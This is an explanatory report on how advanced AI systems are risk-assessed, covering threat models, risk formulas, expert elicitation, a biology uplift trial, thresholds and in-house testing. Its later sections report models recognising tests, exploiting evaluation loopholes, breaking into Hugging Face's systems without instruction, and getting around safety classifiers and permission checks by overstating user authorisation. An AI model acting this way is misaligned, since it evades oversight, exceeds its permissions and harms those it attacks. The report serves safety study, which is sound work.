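# Assessing the risks of advanced AI: company tests, outside audits and threat analysis

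## What a complete risk assessment has to establish

A risk assessment of an advanced AI system is an attempt to find out what harm the system could cause, how likely and severe that harm would be, and how much the developer's precautions reduce the risk. These systems are general-purpose models that can write software, answer scientific questions and, increasingly, work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Developers test the models before release and publish part of the results in a document called a system card. Government institutes and independent organisations also test some of them. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model, to whom, and with what restrictions.

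The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) is a review of the science by 96 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by the countries that met at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit on AI safety. According to the report, a rigorous risk assessment combines several kinds of evaluation, both of the system and of how people use it, with threat analysis that looks ahead to harms that have not happened yet. Evaluators need technical skill that keeps up with the models, enough time, and more direct access than they had when the report was written to the models, the training data, the methods and the company's own test results. Companies, the experts wrote, "typically do not have strong incentives to grant these".

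In older safety-critical industries, engineers analyse the causes and consequences of failure before they finish a design, then decide whether the risk is acceptable. AI developers mostly build first, then test the finished model and try to infer the level of risk from the scores. Bengio warned that this order can lead assessors to miss or misjudge the most important risks. He added that nobody yet had a fully validated, systematic way to estimate how likely or severe the harms from general-purpose AI are. Some companies had also given outside evaluators only several days with a new model before release.

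### What the 2026 edition changed

The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), places assessment inside a larger cycle of risk management with four categories:

- **Risk identification** means finding and describing the risks. Threat modelling belongs here.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation** means working out how large a risk is and comparing it with a criterion of acceptability. Model tests, red-teaming and audits belong here.
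- **Risk mitigation** means choosing and applying controls, such as restrictions on who may use a model.
- **Risk governance** connects all of this to the organisation's decisions and settles who is responsible for what. The writers put it at the centre of the cycle because the other three depend on it.

An assessor spends most of their time on the first two categories but must also check whether the controls work and whether anyone inside the company follows the written procedure, because both affect the size of the risk.

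Bengio and colleagues reported that models distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in evaluations more often than a year before, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release. They also reported that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which set out the risks a developer tests for and what it does about them. But there were no standardised external audits of whether companies followed these frameworks, and no established way to validate a developer's decision that the remaining risk is acceptable.

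The 2026 edition also puts the point about incentives in a wider economic context. Much of the harm from an AI system would fall on people other than its maker and customers, and a company that delays a release for more testing may lose business to a less careful rival. The European Union and California have started to turn some voluntary practices into legal duties, but too recently for anyone to know the effect. None of this changes the 2025 finding. If anything, the case for outside access is stronger, because a test score on its own now deserves less trust.

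### Hazard, risk, evaluation, audit

A *hazard* is any event or activity that could cause harm. *Risk* combines the probability of a harm with its severity. People often confuse the two in discussions of AI. A model that can find flaws in software is a hazard, but the size of the risk depends on who gets the model, what they attack, how well the targets defend themselves, how much damage a successful break-in does, and what attackers could already do without the model. *Marginal risk* is the risk that a model adds beyond what existing models and other technologies pose. A model can score highly on a test while adding very little marginal risk.

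*Evaluation* has a wide and a narrow sense. In the 2025 edition Bengio used it for any systematic assessment of a system's performance, capabilities, vulnerabilities or impacts, audits included. The narrow sense is more practical for anyone running an assessment: an evaluation is a test of a model or its safeguards. Bengio described four layers of testing:

1. Model testing measures performance on proxy tasks, often with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks that makes models comparable.
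2. *Red-teaming* sets dedicated people, sometimes with automated tools, to search for vulnerabilities and opportunities for misuse. A red team can adapt its attack to the system in front of it, which a benchmark cannot do.
3. Field testing examines the system under real-world conditions. One variant, the uplift study, compares what people achieve with the model and without it.
4. Long-term impact assessment follows the effects on people and institutions over time.

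The experts judged that all four layers are necessary but not sufficient, even together. For example, a red team's failure to find problems does not prove that there are none.

An *audit* is an independent check of a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard, using non-public information. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) requires that the auditor have formal access to the system and that the audit end in a determination, such as pass or fail, that other people can act on. These requirements help distinguish an audit from looser kinds of scrutiny, such as a journalist exposing a flaw from outside, even though the journalist may do more good than an auditor.

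The term "audit" is used less strictly and does not always imply independence. The 2025 edition described audits as typically done by an independent third party, while the 2026 glossary also includes internal audits. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) recommends an internal audit team that checks the work of the company's own risk managers and gives the board independent information. Such a team can catch many problems, but according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), outside stakeholders and the public do not see internal audits as credible or independent.

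### First, second and third parties

The usual labels describe the examiner's relation to the developer. First-party work is the developer examining itself. Beyond that, writers disagree.

Auditing terms vary between papers. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) defines a second-party auditor as a contractor of the developer, such as a consulting firm, and a third-party auditor as one that has no contract with the developer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes the same distinction but calls an outsider hired by the company "external" and reserves "third-party" for one the company has not hired. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) uses "second party" for a contractual counterparty, such as a public body that checks software it is buying. In *Pragmatic auditing* (2024), the second party can even be another team in the same company. A reader who sees "third-party tested" in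 a system card therefore needs to check how the tester was related to the developer.

Counting a developer's contractors as "second-party" evaluators suits frontier AI best, because the conflict of interest usually comes from payment. Applied strictly, however, this definition leaves few third parties with useful access, because developers restrict outside access to their most advanced models and an evaluator with no agreement normally sees only what a customer sees. A workable usage is to call a test a *third-party evaluation* when the organisation that runs it is independent of the developer, and to record separately the details of any contract, including who paid, who chose the questions and who could have blocked publication. An evaluator that fails on those points is second-party in substance, however the system card describes the work. The closest form of outside scrutiny is *embedded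 assessment*, in which third-party evaluators have employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) proposed giving third-party auditors secured access to private information so that they could judge whether a developer's safety and security claims were accurate, but acknowledged that nobody had established the techniques for doing so. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concludes that full auditing of leading AI companies does not yet exist. It lists a review by the research organisation METR as one of the first examples, at the first of its assurance levels. METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its own models.

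### Five questions, and who can answer them

Suppose a company has trained a model that may help attackers break into computer networks. Such an attack happens in stages, as the attackers look for targets and weaknesses, develop a way in, use it, keep their access, and then steal data or destroy systems. A complete assessment of the model has to answer five questions.

| Question | For the network-attack model | Main source of the answer |
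|---|---|---|
| What harm is possible? | Which attackers would gain, at which stage, and who would suffer? | Threat analysis |
| What can the model do? | Can it find and exploit a flaw in a defended network? | Internal evaluation, with third-party evaluation as a check |
| Do the safeguards hold? | Can a determined user get past the refusals and the monitoring? | Internal and third-party evaluation |
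| Does the company do what it says? | Does it monitor accounts and contain the model during its own tests? | Audit or embedded assessment |
| How sure can anyone be? | Would the tests have found the danger if it were there? | All three strands together |

Threat analysts start with what attackers can already do. A criminal group may have many stolen passwords but nobody who can write an exploit, so a model that writes exploits would remove its main obstacle. A state agency with its own specialists may gain only speed. The company learns from this analysis which abilities to test and how bad a failure would be, but not whether the model has those abilities.

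A complete risk assessment requires the company to run the model, and its own staff are usually best placed to do so. They can use versions without the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, and they know how it was built. But their results do not fully establish how dangerous the model would be in practice. Bengio and colleagues point out that most cyber evaluations test isolated skills instead of a whole attack, and that results from tests in which the model can read a program's source code do not reliably carry over to targets whose code the attacker cannot see. The results can also depend heavily on which test is chosen. One AI system placed in the top 3% of a 2025 hacking competition at high-school level but solved none of the challenges in a professional one. Models have improved since, but a company that reported only one of these results would still mislead its readers.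 Internal testers also cannot settle whether their employer reports its results fairly.

Third-party evaluators can repeat the important tests, try attacks that the company did not think of, and, with enough access, compare its conduct with its promises. But they depend on what the company shows them, and they are no better than anyone else at predicting what criminals will do with a released model. They currently spend most of their effort on the second question. *Frontier AI Auditing* finds that outside assessments concentrate on what models can do and, increasingly, on how they tend to behave, with comparatively little attention to risk governance, safety culture or controls on the platform through which people use the model. The fourth question therefore has the weakest evidence, and it is also the one on which a company's own answer is least credible.

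A case from the summer of 2026 shows why a capability assessment is not enough. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* that the US government had asked OpenAI to limit the preview of its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" to allow time for capability assessments. The public release followed on 9 July. That same month, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being instructed to. In Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, Bengio, co-chair of a UN scientific panel on AI, gives three conditions for losing control of a system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. A capability assessment measures only the second.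 The environment in this case was OpenAI's own test setup, which an assessment of the product customers will receive has no particular reason to examine. A threat analysis that considered only human attackers would also have missed the danger.

No one type of assessment specialises in the fifth question, which is about confidence. A low score may mean that the model lacks an ability, that the testers did not draw it out, or that the model recognised the test and held back. Assessors can narrow down these explanations when different methods, run by people with different interests, support the same conclusion. One of the main evidence gaps that Bengio identified in 2025 was how to combine results from several layers of testing into something a decision-maker can use.

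### The order of the work

Each step depends on the one before it, so the sequence matters.

1. Analysts work out how harm could happen, ideally before the developer has finished the model, and the company fixes in advance the results that would oblige it to act (its thresholds).
2. The company tests the model and its safeguards against that analysis.
3. The company and the outside evaluators choose which findings and practices outsiders should examine.
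4. They agree on access, which can range from the model's outputs alone to its weights and internal states, and on staff and time. These talks should begin during the first step. An evaluator who receives the model a few days before launch can do little with even generous access.
5. The outsiders carry out their tests and audits, and the company repairs what they find and tests again.
6. Someone with the authority to stop a release combines the evidence into one judgement, sometimes in the form of a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

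When the model, its safeguards or its users change, any step of the assessment that the change affects must be revisited. But *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that companies often update their systems without giving third parties the access they would need to reassess the risk.

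## Working out in advance how harm could happen

A threat analysis sets out who or what could cause harm with a model, the steps that would lead to that harm, and how likely and how bad it would be. Few organisations do this thoroughly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that most do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

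The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. List the hazards.
2. Describe the actor behind each hazard, or the behaviour of the model itself.
3. Split each route from hazard to harm into steps.
4. Estimate how likely each step is to succeed without the model.
5. Find the steps that the model could make easier, and estimate those again.
6. Set thresholds at those steps.
7. Leave a margin for the next model.

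Analysts rarely finish this in one pass. When an expert cannot estimate a step, the analysts usually have to go back and describe the attacker better or divide the step differently.

### Hazards and attackers

Published catalogues of AI risks give analysts a start, but the largest are too long to use as they stand. MIT's AI Risk Repository has more than 1,700 entries. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation SaferAI, show one way to shorten such a list in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They tried their method on cyberattacks, combining types of attacker, target and method of attack into 560 scenarios. They then removed the implausible ones, such as hobbyist hackers attacking well-guarded defence systems. From the rest, they kept scenarios that had been common in the past and in which a language model would help attackers by adding skill, letting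 them do more in the same time, or making something new possible.

This selection favours attacks that have already happened. Murray and colleagues accept this, arguing that entirely new kinds of attack will probably make up a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That assumption seems reasonable for ransomware but is a poor one for harm that starts with the model's own behaviour, such as the Hugging Face break-in, which no list built from crime records would have included. The company therefore also needs a list based on which tools, passwords and networks the model can reach, what it might do with them without being told to, and who would notice.

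Tests for misuse by people need a more specific description of the attacker than "a hacker" or "a terrorist". *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money, and time.

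Zhang wants developers to write these profiles before they run any tests, much as medical researchers publish an analysis plan before they see the data. Otherwise, a company that gets an alarming result in a test with graduate students could decide afterwards that it had only been worried about beginners. The profile matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The developer cannot recall such a model, and an attacker can remove its safeguards, so the profile has to include someone who removes them.

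### The basic risk model

A risk model turns the scenario into numbers. The version that Murray and colleagues use for misuse multiplies four quantities:

*R = A × N × P × L*

The table defines each of them for one kind of network attack. All the figures in it are invented for illustration.

| Quantity | Meaning | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A*, actors | Groups that try this kind of attack in a year | 50 | 60 |
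| *N*, attempts | Attacks that each group launches in a year | 4 | 6 |
| *P*, chance of success | Probability that one attack gets through every step | 5% | 10% |
| *L*, loss | Average damage from one successful attack | $2 million | $2.5 million |
| *R*, risk | Expected damage in a year | $20 million | $90 million |

The model's marginal risk in this example is $70 million a year. No quantity more than doubles, but together the increases multiply the expected damage by 4.5. A company that tested only whether its model makes attacks more likely to succeed would find only a doubling.

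"Expected" means the average over many imagined years. The harm from common crimes in an ordinary year will be roughly that average, but an expected 2,000 deaths a year from a rare catastrophe can mean no deaths in almost every year and millions in one.

The chance of success, *P*, usually needs the most work. Analysts break it into steps:

*P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ*

Here *k* is the number of steps and each *p* is the probability of passing that step, given that the attacker has passed all the earlier ones. That condition makes the multiplication valid. Suppose attackers get into the network in 50% of attempts, take over the important systems in 20% of those cases, and extract a payment in 50% of those. Then 5% of attempts succeed. If the model raises the probability of the middle step to 40%, the success rate becomes 10%, as in the table.

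When attackers have alternative routes, the analysts need the probability that at least one works. For two independent routes that succeed 10% and 20% of the time, that probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%.

The breakdown shows where a model could make a difference, and the steps to study are those where most attackers now fail. If attackers already pass a step 90% of the time, even a perfect assistant can raise the overall chance of success by only about 11%. For this reason, Murray and colleagues do not estimate the effect of AI on steps with a baseline success rate above 85%.

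Analysts have to judge how finely to divide the route. Small steps are easier to estimate and to match with a test. But experts who answer very narrow questions may each have a different attack in mind, so their combined answers may not describe any attack that could happen. Murray and colleagues divide a step until an expert can estimate it, leave out anything the attack doesn't require, and stop dividing when there are already good data on the larger step.

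The analysts estimate the baseline from incident reports, case histories and historical rates, then ask a specialist to check the result. Murray and colleagues tested one of their reviewers by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, along with the supporting reasons, and he objected to all three. The test covered only one reviewer in one field, but few published risk assessments contain any check of this kind, and repeating it takes almost no effort.

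The simple formula also leaves things out, which mostly lowers the estimate. Murray and colleagues do not model the link between *A* and *P*, which tend to rise together because more groups will probably attempt an attack once it becomes more likely to succeed. They also give no weight to routes they have not thought of. They warn that their method probably understates the total when a few extreme losses account for most of the damage.

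### Asking experts for the missing numbers

No test of a model can show how many criminal groups would take up ransomware because of it, or how much a victim would pay. Many of the harms that worry people most also have no past record to consult. Assessors can turn to *expert elicitation*, a structured way of asking people who know the field for their estimates. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent, since it uses the method to estimate the risks of nuclear power plants.

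Murray and colleagues connect the questions to test results. They pick a task from a benchmark and ask the experts to suppose that it is the hardest one a model can solve more than nine times out of ten. The experts then estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to this model would be to get through a given step. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, which gives a curve from capability to risk. When a new model arrives, the company can use its test score to read the risk off the curve instead of assembling the experts again.

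For each question, each expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. The experts first answer alone, then discuss their reasons and answer again, and the organisers combine the second set of answers. A computer simulation repeatedly draws values from these ranges and multiplies them to produce a spread of possible losses. One risk model can take the experts up to a month of part-time work.

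In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), the SaferAI team applied the method by building nine risk models of cyberattacks. In seven of them, the AI systems of the time raised the estimated harm above the baseline. AI affected the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage, and no single factor explained the increase across scenarios.

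I would not lean hard on the totals.

Nine cybersecurity specialists went through the full procedure for only one of the nine scenarios. For the others, language models generated the estimates, and one specialist checked them for implausible values. Where both humans and models gave estimates, their probabilities were fairly similar, but the models' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were lower and had narrower ranges. The human experts also disagreed most about those quantities, and they disagreed more as the hypothetical model became more capable, so the estimates were least settled for the models that a company most needs to plan for. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

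The largest elicitation study on biology is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). Its participants were 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 *superforecasters*, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. They estimated how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that likelihood would change if language models reached certain levels of ability or if governments and companies adopted certain safeguards.

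The median expert put the baseline risk of such an epidemic at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test. Those rates correspond to one epidemic in about 330 years and one in about 67, so nobody will be able to check either estimate against events for a long time.

Most participants expected AI to reach the virologists' level after 2030, but according to the institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 had already reached it by April 2025. Taken literally, this means the median forecast of 1.5% already applied. But the experts may have assumed that a model able to pass this test would also have many other abilities, and a model that passed five years early may have lacked them.

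The estimates are more useful for comparing the risk with and without safeguards. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25%. That fell to 0.4% if the models were protected against attempts to bypass their restrictions and companies selling synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders. The same experts answered both versions of the question, which differed only in the safeguards, so an expert who was too pessimistic about everything would distort the comparison less than the absolute figures.

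### A trial with beginners in a laboratory

An experiment can sometimes replace part of the guesswork. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five laboratory tasks that model the work of building a virus. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

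The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. In the group with language models, 4 of 77 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, and two more completions in the language-model group would have put it ahead. With so few successes in either group, a significant result was unlikely.

The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the rates they saw in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result therefore does not prove that the models gave no help.

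Because successes were so rare, Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that access to language models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have lowered the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it. Participants with language models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 procedural stages that the researchers tracked. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

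The trial covers one threat profile: a beginner with a fully equipped laboratory, about 156 hours of working time and nobody to ask. A real attacker would have to find the equipment and materials, so in this respect the trial makes the task too easy. But an attacker might also have more time, more training or a better model, and 40% of participants in the language-model group never uploaded an image to the model. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. The models are also more than a year old, so a company should not use the trial to conclude that a current model is safe.

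The trial also provided a rare opportunity to grade the experts. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters to predict the result:

| | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

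The virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the least accurate forecasts. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, though the groups were small and Parry and colleagues caution against firm conclusions. A sensible panel would include good forecasters as well as subject experts.

The forecasters also estimated the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%. When 65 of them answered again after seeing the trial results, their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said a future trial showing a fivefold improvement would raise their estimate to 0.7%, roughly double the original 0.3%. The panel evidently believed that laboratory skill is only one of several obstacles.

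### What happens when the factors multiply

Applying the estimate for one task to a whole chain is a mistake. The following calculation illustrates why, but does not estimate any real risk.

Suppose an attack has five independent steps and a language model multiplies the success rate at each by 1.4. The overall success rate is then multiplied by 1.4⁵, or about 5.4. The interval for the per-step figure runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the overall factor ranges from 0.74⁵, about 0.2, to 2.62⁵, about 123. The same data are therefore consistent with a model that makes the attack about five times less likely to succeed and with one that makes it more than a hundred times more likely. The central figure also depends on rounding, since using 1.42 instead of 1.4 raises it to 5.8.

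Success rates cannot exceed 100%, so the calculation is not a forecast. In the trial, 55.3% of the internet group succeeded at the cell-culture task. Multiplying that rate by 2.62 would give 145%. The largest possible factor for this task is about 1.8, and a chain with several such steps could never reach 123.

The steps are not independent either. Someone careful enough to succeed at one laboratory task is more likely to succeed at the next. If the same people pass every step, the factor for the whole chain is no larger than for one step. Hong and colleagues provide a partial check. Three independent tasks at 1.42 each would give a factor of 2.9, but their statistical model, which allows for differences in skill between people, gives 1.32 for completing the three core tasks, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

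The range also assumes that a single unknown factor applies to all five steps. If each step has its own factor, with separate errors, some of those errors cancel and the range shrinks to roughly 1.3 to 22. An assessor could therefore use the same trial to report either that the model might not help at all or that it almost certainly does, depending on an assumption that nobody has tested. A report that gave only "5.4 times" would omit both the range and its dependence on that assumption.

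### Setting thresholds

A threshold should mark the point where the risk becomes unacceptable without further safeguards. Company safety frameworks mostly define it as a level of capability, such as being able to give a beginner meaningful help. With a risk model, analysts can instead set the threshold by working backwards from an amount of harm.

In the invented network attack, the company might accept no more than $60 million of expected damage a year. With the model available, 60 groups make six attempts each at $2.5 million per success, which would come to $900 million if every attempt succeeded. The chance of success therefore has to stay below 6.7%. If the first and last steps each remain at 50%, the middle step has to stay below about 27%. The analysts then use the experts' curve to find the test task at which that step reaches 27%, and that task becomes the threshold.

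In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) reasons in the other direction, from a capability to a loss. His model of individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic has six parameters: the number of people of each type, the share with the technical ability, the share the authorities would stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does.

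He then supposes that AI lets an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps with planning. Without further safeguards, the annual probability of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Righetti values the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion, which he gives as the level of "severe harm" in OpenAI's safety framework.

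Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and supplied their own numbers. Their median estimate rose from 2,000 deaths to 8,000. At the same value per death, the increase is worth about $50 billion, half the level Righetti compares it with. Whether the capability reaches that level therefore depends on which set of reasonable estimates is used. The studies in this area are less independent than they look, because Righetti is also an author of the laboratory trial and the Forecasting Research Institute's study.

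Critics object that these estimates are guesses presented as calculations. Terrorist attacks are rare, attackers adapt to defences, and specialists have argued for years about whether quantitative risk assessment suits terrorism. Righetti himself notes that experts on nuclear terrorism have reached vastly different conclusions from similar models. A busy executive may also remember "1.0%" and forget the range of 0.15% to 13%.

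Defenders of risk models reply that a threshold set without one depends on the same guesses. A company that decides to act when its AI model gives beginners "meaningful" help has already assumed, without writing it down, how many beginners would try, how often they would fail even with that help, and how much damage they would do. Murray and colleagues argue that published numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree. Numbers can also be checked against events. If a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and no increase follows, someone has to review the model.

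The reply is right about where the guesses are, but it does not make them more accurate. Numbers from a risk model are good for comparing safeguards and finding the step that matters most, but poor for deciding close calls. A company that sets a limit on estimated risk has to say in advance which part of the estimate's range must fall below it, because that choice can matter more than any refinement of the model. With a limit of 2% a year, for example, Righetti's scenario passes if the company uses his central estimate and fails badly if it uses the upper end.

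### Leaving a margin

A threshold set at the point where the risk becomes unacceptable would trigger action too late. The company needs time to build safeguards, the model may gain abilities when someone connects it to new tools, and the next model may be much stronger. The analysts should estimate how far capability could rise before the next assessment and put the threshold at least that far below that point. The curve from Murray and colleagues helps here because the experts have already considered models more capable than the current one. If the risk becomes unacceptable at the fourth of five levels, and the next model could gain a full level, the company should act at the third.

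Deciding how large the margin should be also requires a forecast, and the record of such forecasts is not encouraging. The biology experts' forecast for the virology test was about five years too late, so a company relying on it would have expected to have until 2030 to prepare.

The margin also has to cover error in the tests. If testers fail to draw out a model's full ability, the estimates will be lower in every risk model that uses the result. Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that, even after extensive evaluations, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction. A company should therefore state in its safety framework what it will do if the tests cannot settle whether a model has crossed the threshold, and the cautious rule is to treat it as crossed.

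## Testing models inside the company

The developer's own staff carry out most of the tests on a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, and Anthropic ran the majority of the evaluations in-house. (The two names refer to one model. Fable is for general use, while Mythos has fewer restrictions and goes only to vetted customers.)

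Companies test what a model can do, whether its safeguards work, how it behaves when nobody is trying to misuse it, and what happens when their own employees use it. The timing of a test determines which decisions it can still affect.

| Stage | What the company can test | What the result can change |
|---|---|---|
| During training | Intermediate versions of the model, and training records that may show cheating or attempts to leave the test environment | The training method, or whether the run continues |
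| Before internal use | Abilities and behaviour that matter once the model can reach the company's code and systems | Which employees and tools get the model, and how closely the company monitors it |
| Before release | The final version, with and without safeguards | Whether to release, to whom, and with what restrictions |
| After release | New ways round the safeguards, records of use, and incidents | The safeguards, and the company's earlier verdict |

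Companies can easily neglect to test a model before using it internally, because no customer is waiting for the result. But *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it. For example, one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased.

### What each kind of test measures

A capability test sets the model a task and records whether it succeeds. In its biology and chemistry tests, Anthropic looks for two levels of ability. A model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model with CB-2 capabilities could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Success shows that the model has the tested ability, at least under the conditions of the test, but failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it.

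Capability tests also become *saturated* when models solve nearly every task, and can then no longer distinguish a stronger model from a weaker one. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, complains that Anthropic's tests of autonomy have reached this point and that the company is now "going on vibes". Even an unsaturated test may not predict much. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside the specific settings of the test.

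Safeguard tests measure how often the model refuses harmful requests, how often it wrongly refuses harmless ones, and how hard it is to get past the *classifiers*, separate programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges. Testers try *jailbreaks*, inputs designed to defeat these protections, and *prompt injections*, malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads while it works. An average score can hide changes in opposite directions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model improved in long conversations about biological weapons but got worse in those about surveillance and influence operations.

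These tests cover only the attacks that somebody thought of. When a company reports that it found no critical jailbreak, the value of that finding depends on how many skilled people looked and for how long. An assessor also needs to know which protections were switched on. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent that uses software tools and a computer, without the additional safeguards in the commercial product. The model refused a smaller share of malicious requests than any other model in the comparison. This result is more useful for judging how much protection would remain if the classifiers failed than for judging the product that customers receive.

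Companies test a model's own conduct for deception, actions beyond its instructions, and attempts to avoid oversight. Anthropic relies heavily on an automated behavioural audit, which puts the model through thousands of simulated scenarios. For Opus 5.5, the company broadened its testing to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, but it concedes in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that the testing still has limits. Simulations can miss behaviour that is rare or depends on some detail of a real system. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* questions whether the behavioural scores measure what they are supposed to, and lists the use of AI judges as one concern.

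Monitoring a model's use inside the company provides evidence from real work. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it launched other agents with their permission checks disabled. Anthropic estimates that these cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, which could still mean almost 100 per million. The estimate excludes any cases the monitors missed. Anthropic also ranks Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

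### What insiders can see

Employees can test *snapshots*, copies of the model saved at different points in training. If a worrying behaviour appears in a late snapshot but not an early one, they can look for the cause in the training between the two. They can also test a *helpful-only* version, which has not been trained to refuse dangerous requests. An outsider who tests only the released model may mistake a refusal for a lack of ability.

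The company also has the training data and the records of what the model did during training. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic searched these records for cases where the model lied, exploited flaws in the scoring, or wrote about how it would be graded. Researchers with access to the model's internal states can also look for signs that it recognized a test, even when its output never mentions this.

The people who built the model know which results look odd and which tests have broken before. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* says that at Anthropic one team tests for specific capabilities, a second reviews and criticises its work, the findings go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the chief executive makes the decision. The second team can catch technical errors, but everyone involved works for the company that wants to sell the model.

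### Weak elicitation

*Elicitation* is the work testers do to bring out a model's full ability. They may improve the instructions, give the model better tools or more time, or train it further for the task. A company planning a release has an incentive to do less of this work, because less effort tends to produce a more reassuring score.

Repeated attempts can greatly increase a model's chance of success. If a model solves a task in 5% of attempts and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A developer that reports only the single-attempt figure would badly understate the danger from an attacker who can easily try ten times and recognise a success. If a failed attempt alerts the victim, the single-attempt figure may be more accurate.

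When a model does poorly on a test, it is hard to tell whether it lacks the ability or the testers failed to elicit it. Anthropic said Claude Opus 5 was less dangerous in biology than the Fable model partly because it wasted effort checking its own work and overcomplicated tasks. thezvi suspects better elicitation could correct both faults. If so, a user with good instructions might get more out of the model than the company's testers did.

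A single score reported without saying how much effort went into getting it is a warning sign. Testers should report results at several levels of effort. If the score is still rising at the highest level, it is a lower bound on the model's ability, and the company should treat it as one when comparing it with the threshold.

### Evaluation awareness

More testing effort does not help if the model changes its behaviour because it recognises the test. This recognition is called *evaluation awareness*. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that the rate of evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run.

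More recent figures come from Anthropic's behavioural audits. An investigator uses tools that read the model's internal states to review each transcript, and an AI judge gives it a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, collects the results:

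| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The OpenAI figures come from a different model and different tests, so they do not form one series with Anthropic's.

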